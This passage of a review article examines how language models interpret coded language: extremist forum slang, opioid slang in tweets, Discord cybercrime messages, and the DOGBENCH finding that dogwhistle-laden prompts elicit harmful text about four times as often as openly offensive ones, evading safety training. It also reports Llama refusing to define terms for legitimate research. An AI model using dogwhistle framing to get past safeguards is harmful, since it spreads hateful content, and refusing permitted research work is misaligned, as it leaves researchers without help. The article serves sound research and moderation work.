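| In-group words among the 3,050 candidates | 399 | 1,401 |
| Best F1 for classification | 64.4% | 80.0% |
| Gain in F1 from fuller instructions | 9.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Correct definitions with ten example posts | 73.5% | 90.3% |

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because the forums' word lists have different proportions of in-group words. A model that caught 80% of the in-group words on either forum and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would have an F1 of 0.83 on Incels and 0.65 on Stormfront, which has fewer in-group words and more ordinary ones. De Kock and colleagues measured about the same gap, so Llama may have been no worse at spotting Stormfront's in-group words than those of Incels.

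### What instructions and examples add

The shortest classification prompt only defined in-group language. The fuller instructions named the forum and its ideology and listed what should and should not count, just as the experts' own guidelines did. Part of the gain of about ten points therefore came from spelling out what the experts wanted. Detailed guidelines have since proved useful on a related task. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) used a codebook of 26 categories and found that medium-sized and large open-weight models could identify a broad range of antisemitic tropes. Those tropes are recurring themes, though, and a writer can express them without any coded word.

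When the classification prompt included example posts, most models caught more of the in-group words but also flagged more ordinary words, so recall rose and precision fell. F1 did not consistently improve. De Kock and colleagues suggest that the posts tie the word to the group, because the prompt says where they came from. This could lead models to flag an ordinary word shown with ten posts by white supremacists, even if the posts use it in the ordinary way.

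Llama-3.3 70B also over-flagged whole documents as extremist. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) used several models to search 200,000 documents from an open training corpus for extremist text, using three definitions of extremism together. Llama flagged 1,262 documents, but GPT-4o mini also flagged only 280 of them. Google's newer Gemma 4 flagged 390, and GPT-4o mini also flagged 217 of those. Gemma 4 was much more selective, although it probably missed more extremist documents.

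Retrieval scores followed much the same pattern as classification scores. De Kock and colleagues had expected retrieval to be harder, since most words in a post are ordinary, but they scored only one chosen word per post. A model's score would not drop if it flagged five innocent words alongside the right one, so the scores do not measure how many false alarms a moderator would face.

### Familiar parts and unfamiliar meanings

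Members of the Incels forum often coin words by combining familiar parts. "Looksmaxx", for instance, means to improve one's appearance, and "tallcel" means a tall incel. Of the 1,401 in-group words from the forum, 570 contain one of just seven such parts. Even if a model has not encountered a compound before, it can recognise the familiar part and infer that the word is in-group slang.

When de Kock and colleagues left out these 570 words, F1 fell by an average of 13.5 points across the models, and the best score fell from 80.0% to 71.0%. The compounds were easier to spot than the other words. Removing them also lowers the proportion of in-group words, but that explains only a little of the drop, since it would lower the score of the imaginary model described above only from 0.83 to 0.80.

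A model can recognise which group a slang word comes from without knowing what the word means. Llama decoded words with affixes such as "-cel" about as well as words without them, and it sometimes took "-cel" to have something to do with excelling.

Example posts helped most on the decoding task. Llama correctly defined 44.7% of the words from the Incels forum when given only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given the forum's name, its ideology and ten posts. This doubling does not apply to extremist language in general. On Stormfront words, Llama's accuracy improved greatly with one post but little with nine more, reaching 73.5%.

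The difference makes sense given how the two groups form their words. A reader can often work out what a slang word means from ten sentences about dating or exercise. Many Stormfront terms are acronyms or symbols, and no number of sentences will reveal what the letters stand for. For example, KLASP is a Ku Klux Klan sign-off that stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle" and is listed in the ADL's public database of hate symbols. Llama gave it a plausible but invented meaning, "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount".

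Examples can also mislead models. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts that de Kock and colleagues supplied as examples of the term were about actual helicopters. They selected posts containing the word without checking that it was used in its coded sense. Llama sometimes did worse with one example than with none, because it fitted its definition too closely to that post.

This may also explain why examples helped here but did little for GPT-4 in the test by Kruk and colleagues. Llama's training data probably contained much less about an obscure forum word than GPT-4's did about a famous dogwhistle, so examples of the word in use added more information. The 90.3% figure still comes from favourable conditions. The prompt identified the word as in-group language and included the name of its forum, and only one expert per forum judged the definitions. The posts also end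 in November 2024, so the result does not cover terms coined since.

The remaining errors can be serious. When de Kock and colleagues had Llama translate an Incels post into plain English, it rendered a phrase for committing mass murder as "extreme emotional distress or rage" and a word for suicide as forming romantic relationships. A moderator relying on that translation would have seen nothing urgent. In a few cases, Llama refused to define a term because the term was hate speech, mostly when the prompt did not mention that the work was research. These refusals lower its scores, even if it could have defined the term.

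### Further training on forum posts

De Kock and colleagues also tried domain adaptation, which means training an existing model further on text from the setting where it will be used. They started with XLM-T, a small text classifier already trained on social media posts in many languages. They trained it to predict missing words in about nine million posts from each forum, then to rate how radical a text was and how urgently someone should intervene. They trained it for the rating task on a separate set of 2,650 labelled English texts, mostly jihadist or from the alt-right.

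Further training on both forums raised F1, averaged over the categories, from 56.4% to 60.0% for rating radicalisation and from 64.6% to 66.7% for rating urgency. XLM-T did best when it learned a related task at the same time, such as naming the ideology. With Incels posts, that setting reached 62.1% on radicalisation, 5.2 points more than without them.

Incels posts alone raised the urgency score by 3.5 points, while Stormfront posts alone lowered it slightly. This is a little odd if vocabulary is the explanation, because Stormfront is much closer in ideology to the alt-right texts. The model may have picked up something more general, such as how people write on hostile forums. The hate speech detection results fit the vocabulary explanation better, since Stormfront posts improved detection of hatred against immigrants and Incels posts improved detection of hatred against women, by 1.1 points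 each.

The experiments show that extra training on forum posts can improve the classification of extremist texts in English, with little benefit in French. None of these tasks required XLM-T to say what a word means, and De Kock and colleagues did not test whether the same training would help a chatbot like Llama define coded terms.

### Whether filtered training data weakens recognition

Developers commonly remove toxic text from training data so that models are less likely to produce it. De Kock and colleagues, who presented their work at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, argue that this leaves models badly prepared to recognise extremist language. They suggest developing separate models for writing and for monitoring.

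The study did not test whether filtering toxic text out of training data makes models worse at recognising coded language. A test would need two models that differ only in whether their training data included toxic text, and the study used seven existing chatbots. The gains from domain adaptation are consistent with this idea, but training on relevant text tends to help with related tasks whether or not the original data was filtered.

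*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports an older experiment that tested filtering directly, though for toxic language in general. Researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, a large collection of web text, with different amounts of toxic material removed. The strictest filter lowered performance on four tests of toxicity identification by an average of 5.2%. Removing the least toxic text instead raised it by 1.4%.

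Having less text to learn from does not seem to be the main reason for the model's decline. The strictest filter discarded 39% of the collection, but when the researchers filtered for writing quality instead and discarded 54%, toxicity identification improved by 1.8%.

Nearly all of the average decline came from two of the four tests, and the result most relevant to coded language is less alarming. ToxiGen, a set of statements designed to include subtle and implicit hatred, is the closest of the four to a test of dogwhistles, and even strict filtering lowered the score on it only from 91.1 to 90.2.

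In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on a constant amount of clean text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a loosely moderated forum. These posts made up as much as 25% of the training data. Detection of toxic text on ToxiGen improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also separated toxic from harmless text better, by about one percentage point on average.

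Models trained on more 4chan posts also had more training data in total, and Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model with the same amount of harmless text added instead. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra data. Still, the result is consistent with the filtering experiment.

Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the need for separate models. A model trained with 10% 4chan posts initially wrote more toxic text than one trained on clean data, but it became the less toxic of the two when they adjusted both models' internal activations to suppress toxicity. At the strongest setting, the 4chan model's toxicity score was 2.63 out of 100, against 19.82 for the clean-data model, although the 4chan model's general language modelling suffered more. A developer might therefore be able to keep the knowledge and still control the output.

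*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found in small-scale experiments that filtering training data can also make models less biased. Models trained on filtered data can still learn to refuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did little better than chance on medical exam questions. When the filter removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, these models learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on unfiltered data.

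That finding may not carry over to coded requests. A medical question usually looks medical, so a model can recognise the topic even when it can't answer the question. A request for "blues" has no such clue if the model's training data didn't include the drug sense of the word.

Nikolaev and Mattheis searched the training corpus and estimate that, even after filtering, it contains at least hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. She judged ten to be extremist and six more to be hate speech. Much of the corpus comes from web collections that other developers also use, so most general-purpose models were probably trained on some of this material.

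The experiments on toxic data make it plausible that heavy filtering weakens recognition of coded terms, but they measured toxicity in general and used models far smaller than today's chatbots. The effect would also depend on which documents a filter removes, since forum posts show how a coded term is used and articles about extremism explain what it means. A filter that reacts to offensive words could easily remove an article that explains a dogwhistle and keep a post that uses it.

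## The case that models read coded words well when they have context

The most direct evidence for this view comes from the opioid study by Carpenter and colleagues, published in March 2026. Researchers who follow the overdose crisis through social media usually find posts by searching for a list of drug words, but ambiguous slang makes such lists hard to build. Searching for "smack", for example, finds posts about heroin that a list without it would miss, but also thousands of posts about hitting things. Carpenter and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sort the posts instead. The developers have since replaced all four with newer models.

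### Opioid slang in tweets

All three of the study's tasks used the same prompt, which told the model that it was "particularly hip with online slang" and gave it a batch of tweets. The model reasoned about whether each tweet referred to opioid use, then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". The prompt never named the slang word, but it named opioids, which is a strong hint. GPT-3 had decoded far more dogwhistles when Mendelsohn and colleagues hinted at a secret meaning. A chatbot that receives an ordinary message gets no such help.

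For the first task, Carpenter and colleagues searched a random 1% sample of tweets from September 2022. They found 492 tweets containing "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand, and 5,895 containing "smack". One of the researchers labelled each tweet as opioid-related, not opioid-related or unsure. The results tables contain 37 opioid-related "fenty" tweets (the paper's text gives 33) and 28 opioid-related "smack" tweets. For scoring, the researchers counted every "unsure" from a model or the annotator as "not opioid-related".

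| | "Fenty": found, of 37 | False alarms | F1 | "Smack": found, of 28 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 0 | 0.972 | 23 | 9 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 0 | 0.943 | 25 | 5 | 0.862 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 6 | 0.925 | 27 | 45 | 0.540 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28 | 3 | 0.824 | 25 | 8 | 0.820 |

A word list must either accept every use of a word or reject every use. Accepting every tweet that contains the word gives an F1 of 0.126 for "fenty" and 0.009 for "smack". Carpenter and colleagues present these figures as the best a word list can do, but the figures are not scores for any published list, and almost any method that uses the rest of the tweet would beat them.

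The false alarms are better evidence of skill. Of the 5,765 "smack" tweets that the annotator had ruled out, GPT-5 and GPT-4 flagged none, Claude flagged one and Gemini flagged 20. Most of the false alarms in the table (46 of the 67 for "smack") were tweets that the annotator had marked "unsure", so nobody can say how often the models were right to flag them.

### The missing "lean" tweets

The results for a third word, "lean", are weaker evidence than they look. The word can refer to a drink made with codeine cough syrup, but far more often it means to tilt, rest against something or be thin. Carpenter and colleagues had about 57,000 "lean" tweets, too many to label by hand, so they ran only GPT-4 on them. The annotator then checked every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged, marked as uncertain or failed to process, plus a small random sample of those it had rejected. Among the checked tweets,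 GPT-4 found 199 of the 236 related to opioids, a recall of 0.84, with an F1 of 0.631.

That recall is too high for "lean" tweets as a whole, because the sample includes every tweet GPT-4 flagged but only about one in 45 of those it rejected. Seven of the 1,284 rejected tweets in the sample were about opioids. If the same share holds for the roughly 57,000 unchecked tweets, GPT-4 missed about 310 more, and its recall was 199 ÷ (236 + 310), or about 0.36. Because this estimate relies on only seven tweets, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over a half. Even so, GPT-4 probably missed a large share of the tweets about the drink.

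The "fenty" and "smack" figures do not have this problem, because the annotator read every tweet. The newer models might also do better on "lean" than GPT-4 did, but they were not tested on it.

### Disputed labels and blocked tweets

A second researcher independently labelled 2,000 tweets from the study. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56 with three labels and 0.69 when "unsure" counted as "not opioid-related". On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators had no detailed rules for deciding when a tweet was sufficiently about opioids. For example, one tweet quoted the title of a song about lean. GPT-4 and Gemini labelled it opioid-related and GPT-5 and Claude did not, and either answer is defensible.

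There are so few opioid-related tweets that a handful of disputed labels can change the ranking of the models. The labels also contain mistakes. All four models marked a tweet mentioning "actavis" as opioid-related, but the annotator had not. Carpenter and colleagues found that Actavis was a company that used to make codeine cough syrup, and concluded that the models were probably right. They still used the original label for scoring, so the published figures slightly understate the models' performance in cases like this one.

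GPT-4 returned no answer for some tweets. Its service's content filter blocked 267 of the "smack" tweets, none of which the annotator had labelled opioid-related, and 987 of the "lean" tweets, three of which were about opioids. The filter mostly reacted to graphic violence, sexual content and other objectionable material, although Carpenter and colleagues had expected drug talk to trigger it. About a hundred more tweets failed for technical reasons, such as garbled characters.

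Because the researchers scored every blocked tweet as "not opioid-related", the filter did little harm to GPT-4's results. A filter would matter more in a study of violent slang, where it could remove the very messages the model is supposed to interpret.

### A search without a word list

In the second task, the models had to find opioid-related tweets in a set that had not been filtered by keyword. The tweets came from 1,628 users in New York and California and dated from 2007 to 2022. The annotator checked 4,062 of them and found 114 about opioids. Carpenter and colleagues also ran six published word lists on the same tweets. The table shows the results for the models and the best list; some of the values were calculated from other published figures.

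| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Best word list | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The models' advantage over the six lists was higher recall. Only one list included a common name for a hydrocodone painkiller that all four models recognised, and two lists contained neither "fentanyl" nor "opioid". Four of the lists had higher precision than any model, because a tweet that contains "fentanyl" is nearly always about fentanyl. Gemini's F1 of 0.544 was barely above the best list's 0.540. Gemini found nearly all the relevant tweets but raised many false alarms, while the list was usually right about the tweets it flagged but missed most of the relevant ones.

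Whether high recall or high precision is better depends on the purpose. Carpenter and colleagues prefer high recall because a person can review what the model collects. An automatic system that acted on every flag would need more precision.

The recall figures have the same weakness as the one for "lean". The annotator checked every tweet that GPT-4 flagged or marked as uncertain, but only 1,500 of those it rejected, leaving about 264,000 unchecked. An opioid-related tweet that GPT-4 rejected was therefore unlikely to be among the 114, even if another model or a word list would have caught it. The comparison favours GPT-4 most, and every method's real recall is probably lower than reported.

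### Slang replaced by Pokémon names

A model might do well on "smack" because it has often seen the word used for heroin. The third task tested how well models could interpret terms without that knowledge. Carpenter and colleagues took 80 opioid-related tweets, ten for each of eight slang terms, and 80 innocent tweets containing the same terms. They replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon character, choosing these names because many are blends or slight variations of existing words, as new slang often is.

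With the names in place, the models' average precision was 0.981 and their average recall was 0.587. A typical model found about 47 of the 80 opioid-related tweets and wrongly flagged about one other tweet. So in nearly three out of five opioid-related tweets, the other words were enough to identify the subject. A mention of withdrawal or an overdose shows what kind of thing the writer is talking about, whatever the drug is called. A tweet about having some for the weekend lacks that context, so a model that doesn't label it as opioid-related has made no obvious mistake.

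The models had done much better on the original tweets, with F1 scores from 0.889 to 1.000. The lowest score corresponds to missing 16 of the 80 opioid-related tweets, with no false alarms. At least 17 of the 33 misses after the replacement therefore came from losing the familiar word. Context helps a good deal, but these models also relied heavily on already knowing the slang.

The original scores may be slightly inflated, because some of the tweets came from the set the researchers had used to refine the prompt. The high precision after replacement is also less impressive than it sounds, because once a Pokémon name has replaced "fenty" in a tweet about make-up, nothing in the tweet suggests opioids.

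Pokémon names could make the task either harder or easier than real new slang would. Models strongly associate these names with the game, so they may misread a tweet as being about it. But real coded terms often have an innocent meaning too, and dealers choose them to fit into a sentence more naturally than a Pokémon name does. Nobody tested people on the altered tweets, so we can't tell whether 0.587 is below what a careful human reader would score.

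### Hard messages and the conversation around them

In the opioid study, the context is the rest of a single tweet. Okatsu and colleagues measured how much a surrounding conversation helps, in the same July 2026 study that supplied some of the evidence that newer models still miss coded meanings. They used 100 messages, chosen to be difficult, from almost 1.3 million posted on 55 Discord servers related to cybercrime and other harmful activity. In 73 of the 100, at least one term had a relevant meaning that was missing from Wiktionary, the free online dictionary.

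Three graduate students interpreted each message three times, with more information each time. The two models, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B, did so twice. Three other students then compared each answer with an agreed reference interpretation and marked it as a match, a partial match or a mismatch. The figures for people are averages.

| Reader | Information | Match | Partial | Mismatch |
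|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Message only | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
| People | 40 surrounding messages | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
| People | Full history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Message only | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40 surrounding messages | 58 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Message only | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 surrounding messages | 41 | 32 | 27 |

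It is soundest to compare each model with itself, since only the context changes. The larger model's gain of 21 matches is too big to be chance, but the smaller model's gain of eight could be chance. This is especially so because each model answered only once per message, with settings that make its answers vary.

In a fair comparison between the two models, they were also nearly level when given the message alone, with 37 and 33 matches, but 17 matches apart once they had the conversation. The larger model's advantage therefore came mostly from its use of context. Adding more text may do little for a weak model, such as the small ones that platforms might prefer because they are cheaper.

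People and models had the same input when both saw the 40 surrounding messages, but the comparison between 5.3 and 58 has several problems. The students worked in Japanese and could answer "unknown", which counted as no match, whereas the models were told to give an interpretation every time. The models' lead shows that they would be useful to a moderator who is new to the community, but not that they reason better about a conversation, because they also had a great deal of knowledge from their training.

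The 62.7 matches that people reached with every resource cannot be fairly compared with the larger model's 58, because the models had only the 40 messages. The same three students also wrote the reference interpretations by discussing their own answers, so their answers were bound to agree with the references to some extent. The references may also be wrong in places, since nobody asked the people who wrote the messages what they meant.

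The marking was uncertain. All three evaluators chose the same label for about 62% of the answers, and the majority decided the rest. Many of the disagreements were presumably about whether an answer was a match or a partial match. Okatsu and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly described a scheme to drive up a price but did not explain that "whales" meant large investors. They count it as a partial match, although a moderator might find it good enough.

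### Fluent answers with the wrong meaning

The models' typical error was to give a plausible explanation of the wrong thing. For example, when a member asked how much "djs" was left, an Australian shopper might have recognised the initials of the department store David Jones at once. The model guessed that the term was about discounts, and its answer didn't indicate that this was a guess.

Okatsu and colleagues explain their marking with sample answers, one of which took a message too literally. It described the message as an enthusiastic greeting for the start of the weekend, but the reference interpretation was that the writer was urging friends to wake up and smoke cannabis. The answer got the day and the mood right but missed the cannabis use, which is the only part a moderator would care about.

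People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had understood a term. With every resource available, the students reported an average confidence of 78.5 out of 100 for interpretations that matched the community's usage and 75.8 for those that didn't. They could look up a term, find a plausible meaning and have no sign that the community used it differently.

The models might have found more hidden meanings if the prompt had told them to look. Okatsu and colleagues deliberately did not tell the models that they were analysing cybercrime, because this might have led them to see crime in innocent messages. The opioid study, by contrast, asked about opioids in every prompt. This difference and the choice of messages probably explain part of the gap between the results. Carpenter and colleagues took every tweet containing a given word, and most of these were easy, while the Discord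 messages were all hard.

### Smaller models trained on the words

Another set of results seems to count against large language models. *The SlangTrack Dataset* (Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,712 passages containing one of ten words that have both slang and standard meanings. "Salty", for example, can describe food or someone who is annoyed. About a fifth of the passages use the slang sense. Most of the words are ordinary slang rather than cant, although "chronic" can mean strong cannabis. The passages came from Twitter and a collection of American writing from 1980 to 2010. The annotators agreed closely (kappa = 0.887).

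The best system was BERT-large, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Aloraini and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further on labelled examples of the task). It reached an F1 of 0.69 for the slang uses, and 0.72 when they added automatic scores for the sentiment and emotion of each passage. GPT-4o reached 0.65 from instructions alone. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini both reached 0.69.

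Sun, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Toward Informal Language Processing*, that small fine-tuned models could match GPT-4 at detecting slang in film subtitles.

GPT-4o had higher recall for slang than BERT-large (0.82 against 0.63), but its precision was low. Only 54% of the passages it called slang were labelled that way, and adding worked examples to the prompt lowered this to 48%. Aloraini and colleagues write that GPT-4o had reduced recall for slang, but the recall figures in their table don't support this.

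A likely explanation is that the prompt did not name the word in question, so GPT-4o had to judge whether the sentence was slang. The dataset would label a tweet complaining in slang about salty soup as non-slang, because "salty" has its ordinary meaning there, but GPT-4o could reasonably call the sentence slang. The fine-tuned models could learn from thousands of labelled passages that only the ten words mattered.

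In *The BD-LSC Dataset*, Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested the same ten words with a clearer prompt. They named the word, listed its possible senses and asked the model to choose one. With a few worked examples, GPT-4o was now more accurate than BERT-large in all three periods, scoring 0.77 to 0.83 against 0.72 to 0.77. The clearer prompt may explain the reversal, but so may a change in training data. This time they trained BERT-large on sentences written by GPT-3.5 instead of real passages, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

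Neither GPT-4o nor BERT-large was reliable on uncommon slang, although high accuracy could hide this. GPT-4o was 97% accurate on "BMW" in recent tweets, which is easy to achieve because nearly everyone means the car. Its macro-F1 for the word, which averages the F1 for each sense so that rare senses count as much as common ones, was only 0.46. Across all ten words, the published macro-F1 averages for the latest period are 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for BERT-large, but averaging the scores listed for each word gives about 0.48 for both.

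Some of GPT-4o's errors were literal readings much like those in the Discord study. It took "germ" to mean a microbe in a sentence about no longer inviting an unpleasant person to parties. It also made the opposite error, reading "rodent" as an insult in a sentence about villagers setting traps for an animal that stole their food. Both sentences contained enough context to make the meaning clear. When Aloraini and Batista-Navarro examined 100 of the model's errors, they found no clear cause for 37.

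### What more context can and cannot supply

Context helps most when a model already knows both meanings of a word and has to choose between them. With "fenty" and "smack", a few words about make-up or withdrawal were usually enough to show which meaning was intended. A longer conversation can also clarify a message that is too short to be clear on its own. If a model knows both meanings and still chooses wrongly, as GPT-4o did with "germ", more text is unlikely to help, but a clearer question or a better model might.

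Context can also help when a word's meaning is new to the model, as long as the surrounding text describes what the word refers to. The Pokémon test showed this within single tweets. De Kock and colleagues gave Llama example posts, which had a similar effect and helped more with Incels slang than with Stormfront's acronyms and symbols.

Neither kind of help works when a meaning rests purely on a group's own convention. People who know what "djs" stands for have no reason to spell it out, so another 40 messages may contain the abbreviation several times without explaining it. Even with the conversation, GPT-OSS-120B completely missed the core meaning of 19 messages. More text can even make a message harder to interpret, because several conversations often run at once in a Discord channel and the model has to work out which messages belong with the one it is interpreting.

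Okatsu and colleagues distinguish knowledge of a field, such as cybercrime, from knowledge of a particular community. A web search can often find technical terms and widely used criminal slang, but a server's private jokes and abbreviations may appear only in its own history. The students' matches rose from 5.3 to 62.7 when they were given the channel history, the search engines and the language model, but they received all three together, so it is unclear which helped most. Nobody gave the two models these resources, so it is also unknown how much they would have improved.

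One practical way to supply community knowledge is a glossary. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, gave small open models a post, a slang term and the term's definition from the community's glossary, and asked whether the post used the term in that sense. Given the definition, a model only has to recognise the term in use, which is the part of the task that context helps with. However, someone must already have written the definition, and the list of senses must be complete. In the study by Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, one tweet spelled out an unusual expansion of "BMW". Every model chose the car, but the list of senses offered did not include the tweet's expansion.

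A few messages stayed unclear even with the full chat history and web access. In one, a Discord member wrote about googling "rw", and the students could not establish what the letters meant. For most of the other failures, the information probably existed somewhere, but a model would have to recognise that it needed to search. Nothing obvious would prompt it to look for another meaning of "djs" once it had explained the term as something to do with discounts.

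## The case that models answer coded prompts they would refuse in plain words

A chatbot can know what a coded term means and still write whatever the user asks for. The main evidence for this view is DOGBENCH, a test from Liu, Lin and colleagues' *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (July 2026). They gave ten language models thousands of prompts containing dogwhistles, then the same kinds of prompts with openly offensive words instead. By their scoring, the dogwhistle prompts led to harmful text about four times as often.

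Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to safety training, which concentrates on openly harmful language. As a result, a model refuses or steers towards something harmless when a prompt contains an offensive word, but not when it contains a dogwhistle, which looks innocent.

### Fifty templates and two word lists

Liu and colleagues wrote 50 prompt templates, each with a gap for a term. The templates ask for texts such as an editorial, a speech, a joke or a short story. They filled every gap with each of 223 terms from the glossary by Mendelsohn and colleagues, which made 11,150 dogwhistle prompts. They then filled the same gaps with 118 terms from HurtLex, a lexicon of offensive and derogatory words, to make 5,900 "toxic" prompts.

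Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, any difference in the answers should come from the term. The templates also allow comparisons between kinds of request. Fourteen involve role play, 11 ask for opinions, 13 for humour and 12 for stories. Each template favours the term, opposes it or is neutral.

The researchers looked for dogwhistles that sound neutral on their own, and tried to leave out those whose coded meaning is already widely known. They matched toxic terms to dogwhistles only by the kind of group targeted, such as racial or religious groups. They did not pair any dogwhistle with a term that states its hidden meaning in plain words.

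Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers. For dogwhistle prompts, it gave a refusal 0, a harmless answer 1, an implicitly harmful answer 2 and an explicitly harmful answer 3. For toxic prompts, the scale stopped at 2, which covered every harmful answer. Liu and colleagues count a score of 2 or more as harmful and calculate the harm rate as a share of all prompts, including those the model refused.

### The results for ten models

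Every model had a higher harm rate on the dogwhistle prompts:

| Model | Dogwhistle prompts (%) | Toxic prompts (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 24.59 | 7.90 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.93 | 4.17 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.75 | 4.37 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.44 | 3.43 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.78 | 5.80 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.99 | 3.72 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.17 | 2.06 | 7.4 |
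| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.09 | 3.09 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.69 | 1.54 | 8.2 |
| Phi-4 | 11.76 | 2.53 | 4.6 |

Liu and colleagues give average harm rates of 16.70% for dogwhistle prompts and 3.83% for toxic ones. Those averages match the results for nine of the ten models and leave out Qwen3-32B, which had the second-highest dogwhistle rate. Including it raises the averages to 17.42% and 3.86%, so the omission slightly understates the gap.

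GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the only closed models, meaning their developers do not release the weights. Liu and colleagues describe them as generally lower-risk, but Gemini's dogwhistle rate was higher than that of five of the eight open models. GPT-4.1 was a little better than average. Its ratio is high mainly because it rarely gave a harmful answer to a toxic prompt.

The kind of request made a large difference. These are the published averages, which also leave out Qwen3-32B:

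| Template | Dogwhistle prompts (%) | Toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 21.54 | 9.62 |
| Role play | 17.80 | 2.37 |
| Story | 14.72 | 1.95 |
| Opinion | 11.75 | 0.90 |
| Favours the term | 21.25 | 4.12 |
| Neutral | 15.29 | 3.88 |
| Opposes the term | 13.50 | 3.41 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models mistake harmful jokes for acceptable creative writing. Humour had the highest failure rate for all ten models on toxic prompts, but for only seven on dogwhistle prompts. The other three, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B, did worst on role play.

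Templates that favour a dogwhistle had a harm rate 57% higher than templates that oppose it. For toxic terms, the difference was 21%. Liu and colleagues infer that an offensive word makes a model cautious whatever the user's stance, while the model's answer to a dogwhistle depends on that stance.

### How many terms lie behind the percentages

The detailed results do not fit a set of 223 dogwhistles. Only one opinion template is neutral, so each model should have given 223 answers to it. Depending on the model, the harm rate for that template is 0%, 2.78% or 5.56%, which matches 0, 1 or 2 harmful answers out of 36. A rate of 2.78% is not possible with 223 answers, because six harmful answers would give 2.69% and seven would give 3.14%. The toxic results similarly fit 35 terms.

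The published rates therefore probably come from about 1,800 dogwhistle prompts and 1,750 toxic prompts per model. That is still enough to rule out chance as the cause of a fourfold gap between these two sets of prompts. But 36 terms are a small sample of dogwhistles, and the results don't identify which terms were used.

Language models normally generate words partly at random, so Liu and colleagues reran Llama-3.1-8B with that randomness switched off. Its dogwhistle rates changed by about two percentage points at most. But its toxic rates in the rerun match those of Llama-3.1-70B in the main experiment to two decimal places for all four kinds of template. That looks like a copying error, so the check supports only the dogwhistle half of the comparison.

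### An editorial in favour of school choice

The larger difficulty is that Claude judged whether dogwhistle and toxic answers were harmful using different information. Liu and colleagues gave it the text and the term for both, but the term's hidden meaning only for the dogwhistle answers.

The phrase "school choice" is on the DOGBENCH list. In American politics it usually means letting parents pick a school outside their neighbourhood, often with public money. The Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles*, the online version of the list that DOGBENCH draws on, gives its hidden meaning as racial segregation in schools. One of the templates is a request for an editorial supporting the term.

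Suppose a model writes a newspaper-style editorial arguing that a child in a poor district should not have to attend a failing school because of the family's address. The editorial never mentions race. Claude is instructed to check first whether the model refused, and it did not. A score of 1 is reserved for neutral, critical or condemnatory uses of the term, so it does not fit an editorial in favour. A score of 2 is for text that defends or promotes policies which, read through the hidden meaning, "reasonably signal" exclusion or subtle harm. Claude is also told that the hidden meaning is segregation, so it could easily score the editorial as harmful.

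It could also decide that the editorial does not reasonably signal segregation and score it 1. The instructions allow either score, but they have no category for a sincere argument about the policy itself. An editorial against school choice would be safe under the same rules, so a model that argued both sides equally well could get a harmful score for one editorial and a harmless score for the other.

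"Cut taxes" raises the same problem. The glossary defines its hidden meaning as not spending tax money on minorities. A reader's comment on *Non-toxic dog whistles?*, a 2021 Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman, quotes a 1981 interview in which the Republican strategist Lee Atwater described how open racial slurs had given way to more abstract appeals, including talk of cutting taxes. That history is a good reason to ask what a particular politician meant, but not every argument for lower taxes is racist, and a DOGBENCH prompt includes no speaker or audience to help tell which ones are.

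Some terms can carry their coded message in text that opposes what they name. The glossary gives the coded message of "affirmative action" as white people being victims of racial mistreatment, and its explanation describes campaigns against the policy. An editorial opposing affirmative action might therefore carry that message, while one supporting it would contradict it. Such terms could partly explain why templates that oppose a dogwhistle still had a harm rate of 13.50%.

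A model can get a harmful score for a term it doesn't understand. The list includes the names of several technology companies, which extremists have used online as stand-ins for slurs. A model that doesn't know this code would answer a request for a joke with one about a search engine. A judge who reads the company's name as referring to an ethnic group might find the same joke hostile. DOGBENCH would then count a failure to recognise the code as a harmful response.

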